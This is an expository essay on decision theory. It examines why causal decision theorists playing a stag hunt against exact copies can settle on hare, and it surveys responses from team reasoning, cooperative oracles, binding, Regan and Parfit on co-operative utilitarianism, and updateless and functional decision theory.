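The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed two standards for choosing between equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it, as both hunters do when they hunt stag. Risk dominance depends on what players would lose by leaving an equilibrium alone. In a game with two players and two acts each, multiply the two players' losses for each equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant:

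$$\text{stag: } (4-3)(4-3) = 1$$

$$\text{hare: } (3-0)(3-0) = 9$$

Hare is therefore risk-dominant. Because the game is symmetric, this means that hunting hare is the better act against someone equally likely to hunt either animal. That is why deliberation that started from even odds ended at hare.

If the hunters care about the total catch, one hunter switching from stag to hare while the other stays with stag reduces it by 5, and one switching from hare to stag while the other stays with hare reduces it by 3. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 25 for stag and 9 for hare, so stag is now risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. When the two standards conflict, Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives priority to payoff dominance.

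Risk dominance is a sensible guide when you face a stranger. You may have no idea what the stranger expects of you, and although you would both do better if you both hunted stag, hunting stag fails if the stranger hunts hare. It is reasonable to start by assuming that the stranger is equally likely to do either, and hunting hare protects you if you have misjudged them.

A causal decision theorist playing with an exact copy still considers the risk of hunting stag alone, but weights it by the probability that the copy hunts hare. Risk dominance in effect sets this probability at 1/2. That is reasonable when you know nothing about the other player, but you know that an exact copy will do what you do.

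The risk becomes relevant again if you aren't sure that the other player is a copy. Suppose there is a probability $e$ that it is a stranger who is equally likely to hunt either animal. If you have decided on stag, hunting stag is worth

$$4(1-e) + 2e = 4 - 2e$$

This is more than the 3 you get from hare as long as $e$ is less than 1/2, so stag is still the better choice if you have modest doubts about whether you face a copy.

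Payoff dominance gives the right answer for exact copies, but a causal agent still needs a reason to follow it. Suppose each copy can choose to follow either payoff dominance or risk dominance. If both follow payoff dominance, they get 4 each, and if both follow risk dominance, they get 3 each. If they choose differently, the one following payoff dominance gets 0 and the other gets 3. Choosing a rule is therefore another stag hunt with the same payoffs, and a causal agent can settle on the worse rule just as it settled on the worse act.

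A defender could reply that agents don't choose what rationality requires. If rationality includes payoff dominance, and each copy knows that both are rational, each can expect the other to hunt stag and has an ordinary causal reason to do the same. This reply works, but it builds the preference for the better equilibrium into the definition of rationality instead of deriving it from causal reasoning.

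### Hi-Lo and team reasoning

Choosing hare in the stag hunt could be defended as at least prudent, but the worse equilibrium in Hi-Lo has no such defense. In Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low. They get $200 each if both choose High, $100 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Hi-Lo is the first of the two button games that Slepnev put to Demski, and the Nice Demon has the same structure with a predictor in place of the second player.

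High is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and almost everyone would choose it without hesitation. Yet the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach argued that the usual reasoning of game theory can't justify that choice. Under that reasoning, you choose the best reply to what you expect the other player to do, and High is the best reply only if the other player is more than 1/3 likely to choose it. To estimate that probability, you consider how a rational player would choose. The other player should choose High if it expects you to, and whether it should expect that depends on what you should do. However long you continue, you learn only that each of you should choose High if the other will, and Low if the other will.

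You could avoid this circular reasoning by assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose either option. High is then worth $100 and Low is worth $50. But this treats the other player as if it were tossing a coin, when you know it is thinking about the problem just as you are. The same assumption would also lead you to hunt hare in the stag hunt.

Sugden and Bacharach concluded that players can ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will do?" In Hi-Lo, the answer is that both should choose High, and each player then does their part. This is called team reasoning, and two hunters who use it both hunt the stag.

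A team reasoner needs some assurance that the other player reasons as a team member too. Suppose that each hunter independently has a probability $w$ of doing so, and otherwise hunts hare. The expected total catch is

$$8w^2 + 6w(1-w) + 6(1-w)^2 = 8w^2 - 6w + 6$$

For this to exceed the 6 they would get by always hunting hare, $w$ must be above 3/4. Strangers may well fall short of that. Exact copies either both reason as a team or both fail to, so their expected total is $6 + 2w$, which is more than 6 whenever $w$ is above 0.

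Unlike the rules for choosing among ratifiable acts, team reasoning can select a combination of acts that isn't an equilibrium. Two players who reason as a team cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and identical autopilots who do so fly on to Betelgeuse. A causal theorist who wants to keep defecting must therefore explain when it is rational to ask "What should we do?", which the payoff table alone doesn't determine.

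Slepnev suggested a limited version in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, the post that led to his exchange with Demski. He proposed that in any game where everyone has the same goal, a player should follow the simplest equilibrium that gives everyone the highest expected utility, and should stick to it however their beliefs change during the game. The players don't need to run the same program or prove theorems about each other's minds. They only have to be rational enough to follow the same equilibrium, and nobody has an incentive to cheat.

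He extended this to players with different goals who can act together so that each gets their highest possible payoff. Selfish stag hunters meet this condition, since neither can get more than 4. Players in a prisoner's dilemma don't, because each would get the most by defecting while the other cooperates. Slepnev regarded this as a sensible boundary between problems that decision theory can solve by itself and problems that require bargaining.

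A reader objected that the rule isn't always best for someone who follows it alone. In Psy-Kosh's game, if the other deciders have all settled on "yea", you shouldn't be the only one to say "nay". Slepnev accepted that, at most, a player is justified in assuming that the others follow the rule, and said he kept changing his mind about the idea.

### Cooperative oracles

Demski preferred an approach that could also cover players with different goals. It builds on reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about how programs behave when those programs can consult the oracle themselves. Agents that use one can reason about each other the same way they reason about the rest of the world. If each maximises its expected utility using the oracle's answers, they play an equilibrium.

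In the stag hunt, the oracle's answers come true whether they predict that both copies will hunt stag or that both will hunt hare. An ordinary reflective oracle could give either set of answers, so it doesn't solve the copies' coordination problem.

With a cooperative oracle, as Demski described it, agents still maximise expected utility in the ordinary way, but the equilibrium they reach is close to Pareto-optimal among the equilibria. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal in this sense if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another. In the stag hunt, this leaves only the outcome where both hunt stag. The players still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is its only equilibrium.

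This standard doesn't always settle which equilibrium the players will reach. In two equilibria of the Chicken game described earlier, one driver swerves and gets 1 while the other goes straight and gets 4. In a third, each driver swerves half the time and expects 2. Moving from any of these equilibria to another helps one driver and hurts the other, so the drivers still need some way to choose between them.

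Slepnev had once been excited about reflective oracles but lost interest. He realised that an oracle could improve on mutual defection only if it had a "will of its own" and pulled the players towards better outcomes, which he saw as solving the game from above. He expected the research to produce many solutions instead of a single best one, and Demski also thought this quite likely.

The same complaint applies to a lesser extent in the stag hunt. Given the oracle's answers, a hunter compares stag with hare exactly as CDT requires. But CDT doesn't determine how likely the copy is to hunt stag, and the oracle supplies whichever self-confirming belief is better for both hunters. The hunter has no reason within its own calculation to hold that belief.

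### Which rules are still local

The rules differ in how far they hold the copy's act fixed, as a local procedure does:

| Rule | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Is the copy's act held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best ratifiable act, ranked by $U_a(a)$** | Stag | Defect | When testing acts, but not when ranking them |
| **Payoff dominance** | Stag | Defect | When finding equilibria, but not when ranking them |
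| **Risk dominance** | Hare | Defect | Yes |
| **Team reasoning** | Stag | Cooperate | No |
| **Cooperative oracle** | Stag | Defect | By the agents, but not in selecting their beliefs |

Risk dominance is the only rule that uses only changes to a single act, and the only one that selects hare. It can select the better equilibrium when the payoffs are favourable, as it does for hunters who care about the total catch. But its calculation leaves out the 1 that each selfish hunter gains when both switch from hare to stag. The other rules select stag because each compares the outcome where both hunt stag with the one where both hunt hare, and these differ in two acts.

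## Whether the failure counts against local procedures

A causal theorist could also leave CDT as it is and accept that two copies will sometimes hunt hare. Critics of the theory can argue against this as follows:

1. Two copies who both hunt hare would each have got more if both had hunted stag.
2. Nothing outside their reasoning stops them. They know the rules, nobody has deceived them, and nobody will punish them for hunting stag.
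3. A theory of rational choice is defective if it permits agents to end up with less than they could have had when only their reasoning stands in the way.
4. CDT permits both copies to hunt hare, so CDT is defective.

The pair could have had 4 each, but neither hunter could have got 4 by changing its own act. Much of the dispute is about whether the pair's alternatives are relevant to a theory that applies to one hunter at a time.

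Wei Dai made the charge more bluntly when he changed the absent-minded driver's payoffs. The driver in his version exits because he is sure that he would also exit at the next junction, and Dai called this reasoning "obviously crazy". A hunter who reasons the same way sees no point in hunting stag because it is the sort of hunter that hunts hare. Dai objects to the reasoning itself, so his objection doesn't depend on anyone's total winnings. But it won't persuade someone who finds the reasoning acceptable. Every step is correct by causal standards, and a critic can reject only the one that holds the other act fixed.

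Another version of the charge compares winnings. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, discusses an argument by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price that it is rational to take one box in Newcomb's problem because everyone can foresee that one-boxers do better on average. In the stag hunt, exact copies who follow EDT get 4 each. If exact copies who follow CDT are equally likely to start deliberating at any probability of stag between 0 and 1, and adjust that probability in small steps, three quarters of the pairs end up at hare and the average payoff is 3.25.

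In Newcomb's problem, CDT requires the act that goes with the smaller winnings. Its defenders usually answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. They can't say this about the stag hunt, because copies who hunt stag also satisfy CDT. But the objection to CDT is milder here, since CDT permits the worse outcome without requiring it.

For some versions of CDT it isn't milder at all. Weatherson sorts causal theories by what they recommend when each act looks best to an agent who is sure of doing it. Applied to selfish hunters who are exact copies, they give these answers:

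| Defenders | Rule | Stag hunt against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Arntzenius, Gustafsson** | Compare the outcomes where the choices match: 4 and 3 | Stag |
| **Wedgwood, Gallow, Podgorski, Barnett** | Compare the sums of the rows: 4 + 0 and 3 + 3 | Hare |
| **Spencer, Fusco** | Permit either act | Either |
| **Joyce** | Let the answer depend on the agent's confidence when it starts deliberating | Either, depending on the start |

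The rule that compares sums requires selfish copies to hunt hare. If the copies instead care about the total catch, the sums are 11 for stag and 9 for hare, so the same rule requires them to hunt stag.

### Blaming the belief

If you were sure that a stranger was going to hunt hare, it would be rational on every theory in this dispute for you to hunt hare too. A causal theorist can say that a hunter who is sure its copy will hunt hare also acts correctly by hunting hare, and that any fault must lie in the belief. Schwarz defended CDT this way when he said that people who don't push in Button have strange beliefs.

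But the hare hunter's belief is true, and the hunter has excellent evidence for it. The belief also comes from the hunter's own deliberation, since an agent who starts with no idea what the copy will do becomes certain that it will hunt hare only because the agent keeps comparing the two acts as CDT requires. A defender can't treat the belief as a fixed input to the theory when the theory's verdicts produced it.

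The defender could blame the starting belief instead. This seems fair when the belief comes from somewhere else, as it does for Fusco's traveller, who has collected money in Hoboken for years and is unlucky in their evidence. It is harder to say what is wrong with an agent who starts at 1/2 because it has no habits to go on. A rule against this start would have to require selfish hunters to begin more than 75% confident of stag, or more than 97.5% if a hare were worth 3.9. Rational beliefs about one's own conduct would then depend on the value of a hare, so the rule looks more like a way of choosing the better equilibrium than a rule about evidence.

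Each hunter can be blameless when it acts, but that doesn't show that causal decision theory, which led both hunters into that situation, is faultless.

### Acts and plans

Perhaps the charge confuses asking which policy would be best if both copies followed it with asking what one hunter should do, given what it can achieve by its own act. CDT answers the second question, so a causal theorist can agree that stag is the better policy.

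Schwarz defends this separation in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, in response to a challenge from Ahmed. Causal theorists like the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would have left you better off. Ahmed thinks anyone who accepts it should accept the same principle for sequences of acts, and he describes a case in which CDT violates the extended principle.

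The case starts with a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box. You then bet on whether the predictor was right about you. These are the total payoffs:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box, bet "right"** | $125 | −$75 |
| **Take one box, bet "wrong"** | $75 | $75 |
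| **Take two boxes, bet "right"** | $25 | $25 |
| **Take two boxes, bet "wrong"** | $175 | −$25 |

The predictor is very reliable, so once you have made your first choice, you should bet "right". If you expect to bet "right" and to take one box, taking one box is best. But whatever the predictor predicted, taking two boxes and betting "wrong" would have paid $50 more than taking one box and betting "right".

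Schwarz doesn't see this as a problem. When you choose the boxes, you don't control the later bet, so you should treat your future act like another person's. The extended principle is clearly wrong for groups of people. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about, and a scenario you can't bring about is irrelevant to what you should do.

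This is a good answer to Ahmed's case, but the stag hunt is different. In Ahmed's case, nobody can expect to profit from the plan that beats Schwarz's choice, because someone disposed to take two boxes and bet "wrong" would probably face a predictor who had foreseen the two boxes, and would lose $25. In the stag hunt, copies disposed to hunt stag get 4 each. Each of them also does what CDT allows, so the best policy requires no sacrifice from either hunter. The separation between acts and policies explains why CDT rejects the best policy in the prisoner's dilemma, but it gives no reason to be satisfied with a theory that allows a worse policy as well as the best one in the stag hunt.

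A defender can still consistently maintain that a theory of acts only needs to rule out the acts that fail its test. But the theory then permits a hunter to hunt either animal and gives no way to choose between them. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT that requires agents to choose the best equilibrium, so he doesn't need to defend the hare hunters.

### Binding

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that agents can end up with a terrible outcome even if none of their choices is irrational. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She likes apple, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces, and staying matters more to her than any amount of apple. Taking a given piece is better for her whatever she does about the others, because adding one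 piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. If she is sure that her present choice won't affect her later ones, she takes every piece and God expels her.

They compare Eve to an infinite panel of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should tell her to take piece 37. They consider that he may resemble the other advisers, which would make his refusal evidence that the others refuse too. They write, "Being causal decision theorists, we cannot condone this reasoning".

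Eve cannot bind herself, that is, commit irrevocably to a course of action. If she could, she could settle on the first million pieces and stop. In their view, rational people who suffer this kind of bad luck are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They also reject any standard of rationality for a sequence of choices beyond those that apply to each choice. If they are right, there is nothing to criticise when two hunters each choose rationally.

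However, the advisers' situation is worse than the hunters'. Taking the piece is best for every adviser whatever the others do, so no pattern of advice that keeps Eve in the Garden is an equilibrium, and the advisers can't rationally coordinate on one. The hunters' incentives leave coordination possible, since both hunting stag is an equilibrium.

Binding would not solve the hunters' problem either. Once they are in their rooms, each can bind only itself, and a hunter who expects the copy to hunt hare would bind itself to hare. A plan made before the copying would help. Suppose an agent knows that someone will copy it tonight and that the copies will play tomorrow. If it settles on stag today, both copies will wake up remembering the plan and expecting each other to follow it, so neither will have a reason to depart from it. Eve, however, would abandon a plan to stop after a million pieces,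 because she would still do better to take one more.

Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a case closer to that of the hunters. Fred says "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he says "0" every time. They think he was irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start to say "1" and didn't. By the same standard, an agent who knows it is about to be copied and could settle on stag beforehand, but doesn't, makes an ordinary mistake at one moment. Copies who wake up in their rooms without warning never had the chance to settle on stag beforehand.

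Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against the general idea that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if only agents who can't bind themselves suffer it. Adding binding acts changes the problem, so the fact that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself doesn't make the result in her actual situation any better. Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding.

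Some theories avoid this failure. Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, the agent does what it would have bound itself to do. It finds the complete strategy with the highest expected value according to its initial beliefs, then performs the act this strategy prescribes for its present situation. An Eve who follows this theory may stop after finitely many pieces. In the stag hunt, the weaker excuse does not help CDT either, because exact copies who follow EDT hunt stag without binding themselves to anything.

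*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* examines two kinds of solution to cases like Eve's: binding, and theories about how beliefs and inclinations change during deliberation. The second kind is unpromising for selfish hunters, because gradual deliberation leads them to hare when they start evenly split between stag and hare.

### Cases where EDT loses

Causal theorists can also object that other theories lose in other games. Arntzenius gave an example in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games. You can bet on the Yankees, to win $1 or lose $2, or on the Red Sox, to win $2 or lose $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. A follower of CDT ignores this and bets on the Yankees every time, for an expected gain of $7. A follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox, for an expected loss of $7, because she reasons that she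 will win more if told she will win and lose less if told she will lose.

Weatherson's example is a guessing game. A fair coin lands, and only Chooser sees the result. Chooser then says "Up" or "Down", and Demon guesses how the coin landed. Demon has already predicted Chooser's strategy very accurately, and wants to guess correctly. Chooser's payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
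|---|---|---|
| **Heads, Up** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, Down** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, Up** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, Down** | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". Suppose the coin lands tails and Chooser follows EDT. If Chooser is the sort of player who says "Up" after tails too, Demon learns nothing from hearing it and guesses at random, so "Up" is worth 34. If Chooser is the sort who says "Down" after tails, Demon correctly guesses tails and Chooser gets 44. Chooser therefore says "Down". But then Demon can always infer heads from "Up", so Chooser gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall.

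Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT, which compares the sums of the rows, also recommends "Up" after tails. Demon then has to guess at random every time, and Chooser averages 127. Weatherson concludes that comparing winnings in one game shows very little, and that defenders of EDT can't coherently use such a comparison against CDT. He doesn't conclude that Gallow is right, since EDT would have the higher average if the payoff of 400 were below 60, although neither theory's recommendation after tails would change.

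Ahmed had objected that an earlier example of this type, by Ian Wells, was unfair because followers of the two theories had different evidence about their own later choices. Weatherson answers that they also have different evidence in Newcomb's problem, since one expects a full box and the other an empty one. In the stag hunt, a hare hunter and a stag hunter likewise expect different things of their copies, so by Ahmed's standard it would be unfair to compare them. That standard would protect CDT from the charge, but it would also protect CDT in Newcomb's problem, where Ahmed wants the comparison to count.

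Weatherson's game isn't evidence against choosing whole policies. If Chooser doesn't randomise, always saying "Up" is the best of the four strategies as judged before the coin lands, so an updateless player also averages 127. Weatherson deliberately leaves open whether defenders of such theories may appeal to winnings.

A causal theorist who uses these games to answer the charge should not also rely on the binding defence. As Meacham points out, a follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit, before hearing from the predictor, to betting on the Yankees. She could likewise commit to "Up" before Weatherson's coin landed. So if an inability to bind excuses bad results, it excuses EDT's losses in both games. It doesn't excuse all of CDT's losses, because binding can't help a causal agent whose predictor made the prediction before the agent was born.

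Even so, Weatherson's argument seems right about the choice between CDT and EDT. It is less effective against the stag hunt objection, which doesn't depend on a rival theory. One pair of copies can follow CDT and get 4 each while another pair follows it and gets 3 each, so following CDT doesn't guarantee the better result, even when CDT allows it. This is a reason to think CDT is incomplete, but a much weaker reason to replace it with EDT.

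### Whiff and Poof

Moral philosophers had a similar argument about act-utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, made the difficulty famous. In his example Whiff and Poof can each push a button or not. The numbers measure how good the outcome is for everyone:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
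| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did. Both have satisfied act-utilitarianism, but together they produced 6 when they could have produced 10.

Regan thinks utilitarians have two equally compelling intuitions. Each person should produce the best consequences they can, and each group should produce the best consequences it can. He distinguishes two questions that other writers had conflated: whether everyone's following a theory *ensures* the best results for the group, and whether it is always *compatible* with them. When copies play the stag hunt, following CDT is compatible with the best shared outcome but doesn't ensure it. When they play the prisoner's dilemma, following CDT rules that outcome out.

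His remedy, co-operative utilitarianism, has two steps. Each person identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave. The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* illustrates the second step. If Poof has decided for reasons of his own not to push, Whiff should recognise that Poof isn't available to cooperate, and so should not push either.

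In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) replies that act-utilitarianism needs no such repair. What you do is part of the circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when we ask what *we* should do. So each of us can act rightly while we together act wrongly, just as each of us can be weak while we together are strong. In Parfit's view, nobody deserves blame in such a case, because only individuals can deserve blame.

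He also thinks the practical problem is easy. Each person should expect the other to aim for the best outcome, because it is the obvious place to meet. If someone has a false belief about the other because a joker lied to them, the joker is to blame for the bad result, not the theory. Even someone who thought the other equally likely to choose either option would aim for the best outcome, since a 50% chance of 10 is better than a 50% chance of 6.

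Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, objects to treating other people's acts as part of the circumstances. Many of those people are rational moral agents too, and what they do depends on what they think they have reason to do. A moral theory can't be just a response to the world as it is, because moral reasons partly shape that world. *Group-Based Reasons for Action* uses a Hi-Lo game with the same payoffs, 10 and 6, to argue that people have reasons that come from what their group could do.

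Parfit's distinction applies to copies with little change. A causal theorist can agree with the critic that the two hare hunters together chose badly, while keeping CDT's verdict that neither hunter did. Hayward's objection is stronger when applied to copies. If your copy follows the same theory as you, its act is hardly an independent fact about the world, because whatever the theory leads you to do, it also leads your copy to do.

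Parfit's easy solution doesn't work for selfish hunters. Whiff and Poof are in a Hi-Lo game, where treating the other player's two options as equally likely favours the better act. In the stag hunt, the same assumption favours hare, because a half chance of 4 is worth less than a certain 3. Hunters who care about the total catch are closer to utilitarians, and the assumption leads them to hunt stag. The stag hunt also has no counterpart to Parfit's joker, since nobody misled the copies.

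The first step of Regan's remedy also works differently for identical copies. Each copy has to find out whether the other is willing to cooperate, but the other is willing exactly when the first is. If both are willing, each correctly identifies a partner, and if neither is, each correctly finds none and both hunt hare. Jonathan Harrison had dismissed an earlier version of the idea as circular or self-contradictory. Regan devotes two difficult chapters to showing that it is neither, but copies who only ask about each other's willingness can still end up hunting hare.

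In other games copies have an advantage. In one of Parfit's examples, two rescuers save 9 lives if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 10 if both choose C, and none otherwise. He says they should both choose A, because B and C are equally good and only A stands out. Exact copies in identical rooms can choose B and save 10, because they know they will make the same choice.

Parfit compares agents in Regan's case to climbers on the lower of two peaks, where a step by either one leads down. He contrasts them with people whose acts overdetermine an outcome, so that nothing would change if only one acted differently. Copies who hunt hare are like the climbers. The three pilots who all vote to divert are mostly like the second group, since changing one vote usually leaves the ship on the same course.

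### Choosing a theory in advance

The case for choosing whole policies rests on self-recommendation as well as winnings. Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that deciding which decision theory to use is itself a decision. A theory is self-recommending, for an agent with given beliefs and goals, if it ranks its own way of choosing among the best. Meacham thinks we should want a theory to be self-recommending, except where the agent expects to forget things, change its goals or fail to follow the theory.

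CDT fails this test in Eve's case, because a causal theorist would rather have a rule that stops at a hundred pieces. EDT fails it in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because before seeing the boxes, a follower of EDT would rather be someone who takes only one. An agent that could rewrite its own program would therefore abandon either theory if it expected to face such a problem. If an agent already follows the policy that is best by its prior, that prior gives it no reason to switch.

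For an agent about to be copied, the argument has more force in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. If the copies are going to hunt, the agent can plan on stag and remain a causal decision theorist. If they are going to play the prisoner's dilemma with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, the agent would like both copies to cooperate and get 2 each. But each copy would expect the other to cooperate and calculate that defecting yields 3. To prevent this, the agent has to give its copies a different decision theory or bind them in some other way.

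A causal agent's choice also depends, awkwardly, on when it is copied. It would rewrite its program to cooperate with copies that don't exist yet, because they would inherit the change, but it wouldn't do so for a copy made yesterday. If it woke up unsure whether it had already been copied, the value of rewriting its program would depend on the answer. An updateless agent hunts stag whether or not the copying has already happened.

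Commitment seems to appeal even to people who have never heard of updateless choice. In the post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes teaching the problem to undergraduates. Many of those who took one box did so because they thought that committing to one box made it likely that the predictor would put a million dollars in the opaque box, not because they were following EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that this reasoning also supports taking one box when both are transparent. Schwarz grants that you should commit yourself if you can before the prediction. It remains disputed whether you should act as if you had committed yourself when you hadn't.

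### Acts the agent knows to be worse

A theory that ranks policies by the prior can recommend an act the agent now knows will leave it worse off. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds such advice insane, though he admits he can't prove this from premises both sides accept. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know that nothing like this will happen to you again. Under FDT, a close relative of UDT, you shouldn't pay, because people who wouldn't pay are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

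How often the two approaches disagree here depends on the numbers. Suppose that ruin is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer threatens you only if she predicts that you will pay. If she is wrong with probability $e$, then judged beforehand the two policies have these expected costs:

$$\text{refuse: } 1{,}000{,}000\,e$$

$$\text{pay: } 1 - e$$

Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million times. With an ordinary, fairly reliable blackmailer, the updateless agent pays too. But if she is accurate enough to make refusing the better policy and you receive a threat anyway, following that policy means accepting ruin to save a dollar, and you can see this before you refuse.

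A defender of FDT could say that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, no one who would refuse is ever threatened, so the agent never has to accept ruin. Schwarz rules out this reply by making the blackmailer extremely reliable but fallible. Meacham considers a related complaint against cohesive decision theory, that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current beliefs instead of its initial ones. He answers that the complaint begs the question if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by current beliefs. The theory's strategies also take account of what the agent has learned, since they can prescribe different acts in different situations. This is a fair defence against the charge that such theories ignore evidence, but it won't persuade someone who thinks only the agent's present prospects matter.

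Schwarz also doubts that followers of FDT do better. If you are already facing the blackmailer, or looking at two full boxes, you get more by following CDT. FDT looks better only to an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole life, and even the engineer should avoid FDT in a world where someone punishes its followers. In another of his examples, having children would make you miserable, and your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you value existing, so FDT recommends having children even though you will be miserable.

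These objections don't apply to exact copies in identical rooms, because the copies have observed nothing that could show the act the best policy calls for to be worse. An agent can therefore accept updateless choice in the stag hunt and still reject it in the blackmail case.

Schwarz suggests that the engineer keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. An agent that cares as much about its twin's prison sentence as about its own cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, and a proud agent refuses blackmail. In the stag hunt, concern for the other hunter isn't enough, because a pessimistic pair still hunts hare. The engineer could instead build hunters who enjoy hunting stag for its own sake and value that pleasure at more than 3. They would always hunt stag with their copies, but they would also hunt stag beside a stranger they knew was hunting hare, and catch nothing.
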